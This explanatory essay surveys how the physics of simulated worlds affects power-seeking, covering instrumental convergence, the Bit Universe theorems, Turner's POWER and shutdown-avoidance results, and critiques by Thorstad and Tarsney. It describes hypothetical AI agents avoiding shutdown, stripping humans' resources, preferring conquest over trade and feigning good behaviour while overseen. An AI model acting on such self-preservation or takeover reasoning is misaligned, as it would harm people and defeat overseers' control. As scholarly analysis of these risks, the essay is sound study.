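# How the physics of simulated worlds shapes power-seeking and resource acquisition

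## Resources, rules and instrumental goals in simulated worlds

A simulated world is a computer program that stores a state and updates it by fixed rules. These rules are the world's physics. They determine, among other things, how resources appear, move and run out, and who can take them. Researchers in artificial intelligence and evolutionary biology place agents in such worlds to see what the agents learn or evolve into. Biologists studying natural organisms can take physics and chemistry as given, but the designer of a virtual world has to decide how matter and energy behave in it (Taylor, 2014, *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*).

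According to a well-known argument about advanced AI, agents with almost any goal will gather resources, shut out rivals and protect themselves, even if nobody gave them these as goals. Simulated worlds are among the few places where researchers can change the laws of physics and see whether agents do this more or less. The evidence is limited, because few experimenters have changed one physical rule, held everything else fixed and measured power-seeking. Most measured something related, such as food eaten or fights started.

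### One forager, twenty steps

Suppose a forager starts with 10 units of energy, uses 1 unit per step, and dies if it doesn't have that unit. Its only task is to be alive after 20 steps. It needs 20 units in total, so it has to collect 10. If food is certain and energy has no other use, collecting an eleventh unit doesn't help, because the forager would just finish with one unit left over.

Now suppose the store holds at most 10 units. The forager starts full, uses 1 unit on the first step and finds 2, but it has room for only one of them and loses the other. If it finds ten units in total, only nine enter the store, and it dies one step short. An eleventh unit would replace the lost one and keep the forager alive, but only if the store has room when the forager finds it.

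If the cap is removed and food grows back, a forager has no reason to stockpile as long as one fresh unit appears within reach on every step, whatever it does. But regrowth may depend on what the forager leaves behind. For example, a patch of eleven units might produce one new unit per step as long as at least one is standing. In a twenty-step task, the forager can strip the patch without losing anything. In a forty-step task, a forager that strips the patch holds 21 units and starves after 21 steps because the patch no longer regrows, while one that took only ten could have gone on eating. Lengthening the task is enough to make taking the eleventh unit fatal instead of merely useless.

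A rival also changes how many units are worth collecting. Suppose it steals one unit before the end with probability *p*. With ten units, the forager survives with probability 1 − *p*, and with eleven it survives for certain, so the eleventh unit raises its chance of survival by *p*. If the rival might steal five, fifteen units are worth having. However, if thieves prefer the best-stocked target, an extra unit may make theft more likely. The forager could also get the same safety by doing something about the rival, so it now has a reason to care who else is there, which it didn't in the first version of this world.

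Bad luck in finding food, like theft, can make it worthwhile to keep a larger reserve. *Fatness and fitness* (Higginson, McNamara and Houston, 2016) models an animal much like this forager, with a capped store, which uses energy on every step and dies at zero. In the basic case, it finds food on 40 per cent of the steps it spends foraging, and predators can attack it only while it forages. The computed strategy with the lowest death rate is to forage at 19 units or fewer and rest above that. Setting this threshold too low raises the death rate far more than setting it too high, because long runs without food are much rarer than short ones and a modest extra reserve covers most of them. Without predators, the best threshold becomes very high. The best amount to store therefore depends on numbers that the modeller chose.

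### Agents, rewards and instrumental goals

The forager is an *agent*. It observes the current *state* of the world and picks an action. The world then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a numerical score for what happened. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as repeating this loop while the agent learns a *policy*, a rule that links each state to an action or to probabilities of actions.

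An agent needs a way to compare rewards that arrive at different times. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count relative to present ones. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines the agent's aim as finding the policy with the highest expected discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. If the forager gets a reward of 1 for being alive at step 20, that reward is worth about 0.12 at the start when γ = 0.9 and about 0.82 when γ = 0.99. A forager offered 0.2 now for something that will leave it dead by step 20 should therefore accept at γ = 0.9 and refuse at γ = 0.99, even though the physics is the same in both cases.

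*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines a world separately from its reward, as a set of states, a set of actions, and a function that gives the probability of each next state. Theorists of power-seeking mostly hold the world fixed and vary the goal, but studying the effect of physics calls for varying the world while keeping the goal fixed.

An agent's *final goals* are the things it values for their own sake. An *instrumental goal* is one it pursues to help achieve another goal, as the forager seeks food to last 20 steps. Food would also help if the task were to climb a hill or build a wall. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with many different final goals share some instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources.

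The idea goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something counteracts them. His later example is a robot that values only winning games of chess. More computing power would help it win, as would money for chess books and tutors, and it could not win if it were unplugged. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that agents have reason to acquire resources quickly, because whoever gets to a resource first can use it for longer and can keep others from it.

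The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that some instrumental goals raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An agent's situation includes the physics of its world, and Bostrom's examples depend on that physics. An agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources without limit to recount them, but only if acquiring resources has no relevant drawback. Bostrom expects expansion into space to be worthwhile because self-copying probes would make each further resource easy to acquire. He grants that an agent without such technology, or one that arrives after equally powerful rivals have taken the available resources, may find expansion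 not worth the effort.

The claim that more resources can never hurt an agent is true only in a narrow sense. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) treat a resource as anything that makes more actions available, including technology. An agent can always ignore extra options, so its best plan cannot get worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that this holds only if the old options keep their value and stay as easy to use, and that even then the gain may be zero. The forager gains nothing from the useless eleventh unit. Stripping the patch violates the conditions, because taking the last unit removes the option of eating later. In practice, acquiring resources takes time, changes the surroundings and can provoke a response, and the physics of the world determines the size of each effect.

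### Seven rules behind the word "scarcity"

Strictly speaking, scarcity means a supply too small for every agent to take all it can use. In practice, people often use the word for several rules that a designer can set separately.

| Rule | What it settles | An example for the forager |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Whether a quantity can come from nothing, or can only move and change form | Every unit it eats was somewhere else before |
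| Total supply | How much there is | Eleven units on the map, or eleven thousand |
| Regrowth | Whether a resource comes back after use, how fast, and on what condition | One new unit per step while one still stands |
| Upkeep | What an agent pays to exist or to act | 1 unit per step |
| Storage | How much an agent can keep | At most 10 units |
| Lossy transfer | How much of the loser's loss reaches the taker | A rival takes 5 units and gains 4 |
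| Exclusion | Whether an agent can keep others away from a resource | It can, or cannot, wall off the patch |

Scarcity and conservation don't have to occur together in simulated worlds. *Artificial life* is the field that studies lifelike processes in software, often with populations of programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Two of its best-known systems, Tierra and Avida, date from the early 1990s. Programs in both copy themselves without collecting any parts, which Taylor describes as "out of thin air", so matter is not conserved. Processor time and memory space are still scarce, and the programs compete for them. A Tierran program can read its neighbour's code but cannot remove it and use it as raw material for its own offspring. Taylor thinks this greatly weakens the pressure to evolve weapons and defences. It is just as easy to specify a world with the opposite combination,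 in which a substance is conserved but so plentiful that no program needs to compete for it.

*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent world of self-copying programs. Each program receives 24 units of energy per round, uses 1 unit per instruction, and can store at most 255. One instruction lets a program steal energy from another, but the thief receives only 80 per cent of what the victim loses, so theft reduces the total energy in the world instead of only moving it between programs.

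*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a game that combines regrowth with exclusion. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, several agents learn at once in one world, each from its own reward, so each must also adapt to the others' changing behaviour. Agents in this game are rewarded for collecting apples, which are a *common-pool resource*, a shared stock that anyone can draw on and that each use depletes. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and an area picked bare stays bare until the game resets. Agents can also fire a beam that removes whoever it hits for 25 steps. Neither agent is rewarded or penalised for a hit, but the victim misses its chance at apples and the shooter loses a little time aiming. Switching off the beam would remove a means of exclusion without changing the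 starting supply or the regrowth rule. So if agents in such a game fight, scarcity is at best a partial explanation, because the rules also give them a way to exclude each other.

### Four kinds of acquisition

The forager's task requires the first ten units it collects. Any agent that can do the task will collect that many, so rising food intake over a training run is evidence of competence and little else.

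*Hoarding* means holding more than an agent can use for its task and survival. Identifying it requires knowing the best stockpile for that world, which can be very hard to work out when the world is complicated. In the model by Higginson and colleagues, for example, an animal with 18 units of food in store still goes out for more, but it is not hoarding, because the chance of a bad run justifies the reserve.

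An agent can also *gain options in general*. A forager that uses 3 units walking to a spot between several patches can do more from there, even though it has fewer units left. Turner and colleagues define power in this sense, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their formal measure, POWER, is roughly the value an optimal agent can expect from a state, averaged over many possible reward functions. Empowerment, an older measure, expresses in bits how much an agent's choices can influence its future states. Either measure can rise without anyone else losing anything.

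*Power over others* is different because it changes what other agents can do, as when an agent guards a patch or knocks a rival out of the game. The strongest sign of it is that the agent gives up food it could have eaten in order to hinder another agent. Without that sign, the case is often unclear. A forager that eats the last apple leaves none for its rival, but its policy may not take the rival into account at all.

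Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, deliberately counts survival, resources and information as forms of power, since each adds to an agent's ability to reach its goals. That is reasonable in a general argument about rational agents, but in experiments it would classify every agent that gathers enough food as power-seeking. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a related point about degree. Most people want to be paid, far fewer would rob a bank, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity. Evidence that agents gather what they need is only weak evidence that they would take what others need.

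### Optimal, trained and pretrained agents

Thorstad also separates the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will in fact pursue it. Bostrom's wording combines the two.

We can work out mathematically what an optimal agent would do, at least in small worlds. The threshold at 19 units is one such result. The theorems of Turner and colleagues are also about optimal policies, and they leave extending them to learned policies for future work.

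Training doesn't always produce the behaviour that works best in a given world. Thorstad recounts the case of an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in a world full of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. This was hoarding in the strict sense, and nothing about the key-rich world made it useful. An agent can also fail to build a stockpile that would have saved it, because trial and error never leads it to do so. Evolution in artificial life has similar limits, since mutation and selection find policies much as training does, with no guarantee of finding the best ones. *Open-ended learning* trains agents in worlds rich or varied enough that new tasks and behaviours keep appearing, which raises the possibility that a habit of gathering formed in one world carries over to the next.

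A pretrained language model has learned from text before it enters a simulated world, and unless someone trains it further there, hunger in the simulation does not change the model itself. Doubling the upkeep cost during a training run changes which policies do well, and so which ones the agent learns. With a pretrained model, the same change affects behaviour only through what the model reads or observes. When Thorstad proposed the key-collecting strategy to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, it rejected the idea, saying that hoarding keys without using them would be counterproductive. However, GPT-4o was only answering a question about a game, and a model may act differently when playing one.

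## The view that the structure of a world makes acquisition useful for almost any goal

Some researchers expect advanced AI to seek power whatever its purpose, because of how the world is structured. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicts that most goals one could write as a formula would give a highly intelligent AI reason to take over the world. Turner uses Marvin Minsky's example of an AI that turns the whole planet into computers to prove a mathematical conjecture. Such an AI would bear humans no ill will, but it would have a better chance of finding the proof if humans used less, because "there are only so many resources to go around."

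If this view is right, anyone predicting whether agents in a simulated world will gather resources should look at the world's rules before the agents' goals. The case for it is mathematical. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that, under certain conditions, an optimal agent takes resources from places it doesn't care about. Turner and colleagues prove that, in certain worlds, staying alive and keeping options open is optimal for most goals. Many of the conditions in both proofs concern the world's physics.

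### Regions, resources and lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a universe as separate regions, each in some state. On every step the agent picks one action per region. It also divides a pool of resources among the regions, and a region's share determines which actions the agent can take there. An action may use up resources, produce new ones or leave the pool unchanged. The model can also represent space travel, by giving actions in a distant region no effect until the agent has acquired and spent the resources needed to get there.

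The agent has a *utility function*, which gives the state of the universe a numerical score by adding up a separate score for each region. Only the final state counts, so there is no penalty for taking longer. The agent follows whichever feasible plan ends with the highest score. It is *indifferent* to a region if nothing that happens there changes the score, so anything it does there is for the sake of other regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind an agent that is indifferent to a region where humans live.

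In their proofs, a *null action* brings in no new resources. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region in which no step reduces the agent's resources and at least one step adds to them, though the agent may need some resources in hand to carry it out. The term is meant to cover projects that return more resources than they use, such as building solar panels. But panels use energy before they produce any, and the formal definition, read strictly, doesn't allow even a temporary loss. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that the agent can carry out with no resources in hand.

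The argument for Theorem 1 starts with an optimal plan that performs only null actions in a region to which the agent is indifferent. If that region contains a cheap lunch that needs only resources the plan leaves idle, adding it to the plan changes nothing in the other regions. The agent's score doesn't depend on this region, so the new plan is also optimal. At least one optimal plan therefore takes resources from the region. This result is weak because the plan that left the region alone is still optimal. A free lunch makes the result more general, though not stronger, because a plan that needs no resources is compatible with every other plan, so the result holds whatever the agent wants elsewhere.

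Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the agent must take the resources. Let *u* be the best score it can reach across all other regions without resources from the neglected one. Suppose a cheap lunch in the neglected region supplies what the agent needs for a plan that scores more than *u* elsewhere. A plan that takes nothing from the neglected region scores at most *u*, so it isn't optimal. Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares a little about the neglected region. If the most it could lose there is Δ*u*, it still takes the resources whenever they allow a score above *u* + Δ*u* elsewhere.

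Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the theorems are easy to prove and will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The useful part is the list of conditions under which an agent benefits from taking a region's resources. The region has to yield more resources than the agent uses on it, the agent has to be able to use the surplus somewhere else, and the surplus must still let it do something there that it couldn't do otherwise.

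### The Bit Universe

The paper's example is a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. On each step the agent can burn one bit per region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its score is the number of 1s, weighted by how much it values each region.

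Suppose an agent starts with no energy in a world with two regions of eight bits each. It cares about the valued region, which starts as eight 0s, and is indifferent to the neglected region. If it leaves the neglected region alone, its only fuel is the valued region, so the best it can do is burn four of the 0s and flip the other four, for a score of 4. If it burns the neglected region instead, it can flip all eight valued bits and score 8. In the terms of Theorem 2, *u* is 4 and the neglected region makes 8 possible, so every optimal plan takes from the neglected region. The agent burns all eight neglected bits, because burning only seven would leave a 0 that it couldn't flip.

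The general result is that if the other regions contain at least as many 0s as the neglected region has bits, every optimal plan burns all the neglected bits or all but one. Suppose the neglected region has eight bits and the other regions contain nine 0s. The agent could burn seven neglected bits and one of the 0s, then use the eight units to flip the remaining eight 0s. It would do no better by burning the eighth neglected bit instead of the 0.

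The agent may burn the region even if it cares somewhat about what happens there. Suppose the region's bits all start as 1s and the agent gives each a weight of 0.1. Burning them loses 0.8 but adds 4 to the score elsewhere, so the agent burns them. Each bit is worth half a point as fuel, because with two units from outside the agent can turn two valued 0s into two 1s, instead of burning one to flip the other. The agent therefore leaves the region intact only if it gives each bit a weight of at least one half. Even then, the region is safe only because it is already in the state the agent likes best. If half its bits were 0s, the agent would burn or flip those. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that at most one 0 survives in any region the agent cares about. They infer that people living there who had their own preferences about the pattern would probably not get what they want.

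### Changing one rule at a time

Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't vary the rules of the Bit Universe. The variants below apply their reasoning to the two eight-bit regions, with one change each time.

| Change | Most 1s without the neglected region | Most 1s with it | Neglected bits worth burning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Burning yields no energy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy cannot leave its region | 4 | 4 | 0 |
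| Energy arrives free and without limit | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Only three 0s remain in the valued region | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| The agent can store one unit at most | 4 | 8 | 8 |

A zero in the last column means that the agent is indifferent to burning the region, so a plan that burns the region's bits scores as well as one that leaves them alone. Every optimal plan would leave them alone only if burning them lowered the score, even slightly.

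When burning yields nothing, it becomes a null action, and the agent has no reason to burn the neglected bits. Confining energy to its region also removes that reason, because the agent can still collect energy from the neglected bits but can spend it only where it has no use for it. The agent is as short of energy as before and still destroys half of the region it values. Scarcity therefore endangers the neglected region only if the agent can carry the energy out.

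Free energy raises *u* to 8, so the agent has nothing to gain by burning the region's neglected bits. But this holds only if the supply covers every use. With only five free units, the agent would flip five 0s and burn three neglected bits to flip the rest. How fast the energy arrives doesn't matter in this universe, because the agent can wait as long as it likes. An agent that had a deadline or discounted later rewards might burn the region if the free energy arrived slowly.

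The variant with three remaining 0s has the same physics but gives the agent less to do. The agent burns three bits and has no use for the other five. An agent that can complete its goal is therefore much less of a threat to a large region than to a small one.

The storage cap doesn't protect the neglected bits. On each step the agent can burn one of them while spending the unit it got on the step before, so it never needs to hold more than one unit and finishes no later than it would without the cap. Unburned bits also act as a store, and in this universe they don't decay and nobody else can take them. The forager with a capped store was worse off because its food came at irregular times and some of it went to waste. A cap would matter here if flipping a bit took two units at once, because the agent could then never flip any bits and would have no reason to burn anything.

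All of this concerns an agent that finds the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their model may have little bearing on the plans that practical algorithms find. The model also has no rival agents, and the agent stands outside the universe, where nothing can harm it. They could represent death with a rule that removes the agent's actions when certain regions reach certain states, but they consider this makeshift.

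### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues put survival at the centre and consider many goals at once. A goal, for them, is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. The exact formula for POWER, their measure of power, is

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V(*s*, γ) − R(*s*) ]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random, V is the highest discounted return an agent with that reward function can get from state *s*, and E is the average over all draws. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for being in *s* now, because the agent can't control where it already is. The factor in front turns a sum over the whole future into something like a reward per step, so the measure stays bounded as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

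Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In a state that the agent can never leave, it gets the same reward *r* forever, so POWER is the average of *r*, which is 1/2. At a junction where the agent can move to either of two rooms and stay there, it picks the better room, so POWER is the average of the larger of two random numbers, which is 2/3. With three rooms, it is 3/4. Partial access also raises POWER. If the agent can stay in its present state or visit a neighbouring one that it has to leave after a single step, POWER is about 0.58 when γ is close to 1. POWER is highest in a state from which the agent can reach every other state in one step and stay there.

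### Why most goals avoid a dead end

In a small example world, the agent can go left from the start into a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or right to the junction with its two rooms, A and B. Going right leads to more POWER (2/3 against 1/2). That doesn't prove the agent should go right, because POWER is an average over goals and an agent has only one. Turner and colleagues use a symmetry argument to get from POWER to behaviour.

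Suppose a goal assigns the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown, room A and room B in some order, and the agent is so patient that only the state where it ends up matters. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and in the other four the agent should go right. Going right would still be best for most goals if the rewards were different numbers. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and room A turns any goal that makes shutdown best into one that makes room A best. There are therefore at least as many goals that make room A best as goals that make shutdown best, and the goals that make room B best put going right in the majority.

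A goal's *orbit* is the set of all rearrangements of its rewards. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that in every orbit at least as many members favour it as favour the alternative. The majority can be much larger. With a thousand rooms beyond the junction, shutdown would be best for only one rearrangement in 1,001. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, moving into the ghost on the left leads to a single game-over screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible final positions. If the rules stay the same but arbitrary rewards replace the scoring, most reward functions still favour avoiding the ghost.

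The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, the limiting case in which γ is 1. An agent with γ at 0 considers only the next state. In the small world, it would compare shutdown with the junction itself, ignoring the rooms behind the junction. Each option is better for half of the rearrangements.

The permanence of shutdown also matters. If the agent restarted at the junction after a while, going left would only delay its arrival in the best room, and a delay has no effect on an average over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues similarly note that most reward functions don't favour a robot staying for ever on one particular spot in a room, though it may well pass through that spot. A designer who let agents restart with everything they had would therefore remove the reason the theorem gives for avoiding shutdown, without changing food,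 energy or rewards.

The option with more POWER isn't always better for most goals. In one of the paper's examples, one path keeps three end states within reach, while another goes straight to two of them. The first path has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but the second is optimal with probability 2/3, because the first is a detour unless the third end state is the best. In a simulated world, collecting a versatile tool that most tasks don't need would be a similar detour.

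The theorems cover avoiding dead ends and keeping options open, but not taking resources from others. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They say they don't yet understand formally whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower other agents. The theorems concern a single agent, and work on POWER for two agents came later. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do prove a result about taking resources, but the universe they model has no other agents.

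Thorstad and Tarsney both question how much we can learn about real agents by counting reward functions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty, which is that designers try to choose good reward functions and don't draw them at random. Turner's dissertation relaxes another assumption, that the agent is optimal. It extends the theorems to *retargetable* decision procedures, roughly those that a change of settings can redirect from one outcome to another. The share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

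### What the agent can observe

The swapping argument counts states, and the count depends on what the modeller treats as a separate state. A critic on an online forum gave Turner the example of a student who records every action in a blog that no one reads. If the blog's contents are part of the state, no two histories lead to the same state. The world then branches like a tree, with the same number of choices at every fork, and POWER is equal everywhere. Similarly, if Pac-Man's game-over screen hides a vast number of different states, most goals would be better served by running into the ghost.

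In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner answers that the modeller isn't free to choose the model. The model here is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. An agent receives observations in one format, such as the pixels of a game screen, and sends out actions in another. These two formats and the dynamics of the world determine a single correct model. Someone who models game over as "5 googolplex" states is making a false claim about what the agent observes. Turner accepts that if the claim were true, optimal policies would tend to die at once.

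A reader commented on *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, another copy of the same post, that this only moves the subjective choice to the design of the agent. Turner's answer was that, to predict what agents will do, one should list the designs people might build and the goals they might give each one, and then apply the theory to each design. He didn't claim that only one design is right. That seems a fair answer, but it has an awkward consequence for simulated worlds. Two worlds could have the same apples, regrowth and walls, and differ only in that agents in the second observe a log of their own past actions. The theory would predict a tendency to keep options open in the first world and none in the second. Yet an agent rewarded for apples would have the same best behaviour in both. The difference comes entirely from goals that concern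 the log, which no experimenter is likely to set.

The same discussion turned to a sales chatbot whose text appears in a world as complicated as Earth, where nothing that happens can stop it from producing more. Turner argued that most goals wouldn't favour any particular kind of text there, because no event could widen or narrow the chatbot's choices. Turner's critic pointed out that a chatbot rewarded for payments might still do best by seizing computers. Turner agreed that one reward function could have this effect but denied that most would. The two were partly addressing different questions. People who run a simulation have usually chosen one reward, and they need to know what that reward favours in that world.

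### Would abundance elsewhere protect a region?

The physicist Frank Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, thinks that conflict over resources is unlikely because there is so much room. In his view, humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around a small planet, while AIs will have the whole universe to expand into. He expects them to leave Earth and never look back, much as most humans left the East African Rift Valley.

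Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the existence of more energy elsewhere isn't enough to make an agent spare Earth, because the agent could take both. One would have to show that stripping Earth uses more resources than it yields, which they doubt anyone can do. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter. Humans already get more energy from the biosphere than they use to collect it.

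The Bit Universe suggests that each side is right in some cases. With a second neglected region of eight bits, the agent still needs only eight units, so it can take them all from one region. If the first region is even slightly harder to burn, the agent leaves it alone, which is the situation in Tipler's world. With a second valued region of eight 0s as well, the agent needs sixteen units and burns both neglected regions. So abundance protects the region that is harder to burn only if the easier one supplies all the fuel the agent can use.

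An AI might never run out of uses for more computing power. *on eating the sun* cites Seth Lloyd's physical limit on computers, under which calculations per second and memory are both proportional to the computer's energy, most of which is in its mass. An agent that always benefits from more computing would therefore always benefit from more mass, and the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. The agent wouldn't have to use up the energy quickly, since reversible computing loses little of it. It would want to hold the energy, and because it would gain from every additional unit, no rate of free supply is certain to satisfy it.

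On the other hand, Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an agent that harvested the rest would lose very little by leaving Earth its share. An agent indifferent to Earth would still take that share, but by the reasoning behind Theorem 3, even slight concern for Earth could outweigh the small gain. It is less clear whether Earth's inhabitants would like what the agent then did with the planet, as the fate of the 0s in a valued region suggests.

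### Would trade be better than taking?

A second group of critics accepts that AIs will want resources but expects them to get these peacefully. Waser (2008), in *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, argues that ethical behaviour is an "attractor" for goal-driven systems, something they tend towards as their intelligence and foresight improve. Hall, in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, relies partly on comparative advantage. In Hall's example, a skilled worker can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while a neighbour, Joe, can make only one of either. Over an eight-hour day, the skilled worker makes 64 widgets and trades twelve of them for the eight doohickeys Joe makes. The skilled worker ends up with goods that would have taken eight and a half hours to make alone, and Joe with goods that would have taken him twelve. Hall concludes that even far more productive AIs would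 gain by trading with humans.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that their agent would trade, but only while trade brings in more than force would. Hall's example compares trading with not trading and leaves out force. The exchange saves the skilled worker half an hour, which is worth four widgets. If taking over Joe's workshop would bring in a net five more widgets a day, the skilled worker would do better to take it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it reasonable to expect cooperation while machines are not much more powerful than humanity as a whole, but they see no reason to expect it from an agent that could rearrange the human region and that humans could not stop.

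How the two options compare depends on what the use of force destroys. Hall cites World Bank figures that put natural resources at only 2 per cent of wealth in rich countries, where education, skills and institutions account for most of the rest. A conqueror would lose much of that wealth in the conquest, just as a program in the world of Jha and colleagues loses a fifth of the energy it steals. But the figures describe an economy that runs on human skill. The prospect of such a loss would protect humans much less from an agent that wanted the land and sunlight and could supply the skill itself.

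Hall concedes much of this. AIs may differ in ability far more than humans do, and an early lead in acquiring resources could widen the gap, which might remove the evolutionary pressure to return favours. Hall also notes that when two agents with different goals can both use the same resource, each advances its own goal more if it, rather than the other, uses the resource.

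## The view that goals and training matter more than the world's structure

Critics of the power-seeking theorems think that goals and training, more than physics, determine whether an agent goes after what would be useful to it. The rules of a world can make food or fuel useful for nearly any purpose, but agents may still leave most of it alone because taking more might damage something else they value, or because they might already have enough.

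### From useful to pursued

Thorstad distinguishes three claims. *Goal Realization* is the claim that some things would help with many goals, and *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that many agents will pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the stronger claim that many agents will pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Arguments that AI could lead to catastrophe depend on the third claim, but Thorstad thinks their supporters mostly defend the first.

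Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from Goal Realization, because an agent can have several goals. In the Bit Universe, the physics stayed the same, but whether the agent burned the neglected region depended on how much it valued the bits there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would agree, and the disagreement is about how much real agents will value what they would have to destroy.

People who expect AI agents to place little weight on avoiding human disempowerment usually point to errors in training. Thorstad replies that small errors aren't enough. An agent that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals but do no great harm. The argument works only if agents care far too little about human disempowerment, or want something else so much that it outweighs everything. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly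 as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, saying that the point of a cure was to prevent suffering.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a capable system with bad goals would behave as people want for as long as it expected them to penalise anything else. That behaviour would earn high reward in training, which would reinforce the bad goals. If so, a good system and a dangerous one would both refuse politely. This argument weakens Thorstad's evidence but provides no evidence that such systems exist.

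### What the shutdown theorems leave open

Thorstad argues that the shutdown theorems give little support to Turner and colleagues' conjecture that optimal agents will take resources from others. For example, an agent might stay switched on and keep its options open to save the whales. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher Thorstad cites, adds that disempowering humans could even reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

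Thorstad's next objection changes the physics of the example by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step, but it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Either designers can make agents safe by adding a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike and treat entering it as equivalent to shutdown. In the second case, counting states is a poor guide to what agents do.

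Turner's answer about Pac-Man's game-over screen suggests accepting the first option when goals are drawn from all possible rewards. But an agent rewarded only for apples has no reason to enter a Dreamland without apples, however large it is.

The counting argument also compares an agent's goal with rearrangements of it, and Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about the agent from these. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Half of the possible rearrangements favour robbery. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, three quarters favour a crime, yet the person is no more likely to commit one, because their upbringing made some values likely and others very unlikely.

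Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, partly answer this by extending the theorem to retargetable decision procedures, including some that learn from an environment. This makes the theorem relevant to trained agents. But it is still based on counting settings, and it doesn't answer Thorstad's question about which settings a competent designer is likely to end up with.

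### Power without any particular physics

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the structural view, but notes that theorems about particular kinds of worlds give only limited support to a claim about agents in general. In his own model, which has almost no physics, an agent maximises expected utility as it moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. Because the agent's goals are unknown, he treats every rearrangement of its utilities as equally likely.

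In Tarsney's simplest sense, one position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about every probability distribution over outcomes available from the other position, and at least one more. He proves that an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the extra distributions extend the original set in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose that position and will accept some risk to reach it. An all-purpose resource, such as money or energy, might expand an agent's choices in this way, although Tarsney calls that an idealisation.

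Most real choices close some possibilities while opening others, and the model often can't determine which option agents are likelier to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. On the first path, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. On the second, it can raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the others at 1 prefers the first path, which gives it an expected value of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 prefers the second, which gives it 1/2 rather than 1/3. We can't tell which path agents are likelier to take without knowing which kind of agent is more common, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can avoid this problem.

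The difficulty mostly disappears when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because such power helps with almost any goal. But whether the agent should try for it still depends on how well it can expect to do without trying. If its best outcome is worth 1 and a failed bid for control is worth 0, an agent that can expect 0.5 without trying should try if its chance of success is above 50%. An agent that can expect 0.95 needs a chance above 95%. Tarsney thinks power will predict much less in a world of many strong agents, where none can hope for total control and trying for it is dangerous.

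Physics matters here because a designer's rules help determine whether one agent can gain control of nearly everything. But one agent's power, in Tarsney's sense, doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. In a group of friends who would each accept any pizza topping another suggested, everyone has absolute power over the pizza. Agents become rivals when they want different things and won't give way.

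### Which goals does training leave open?

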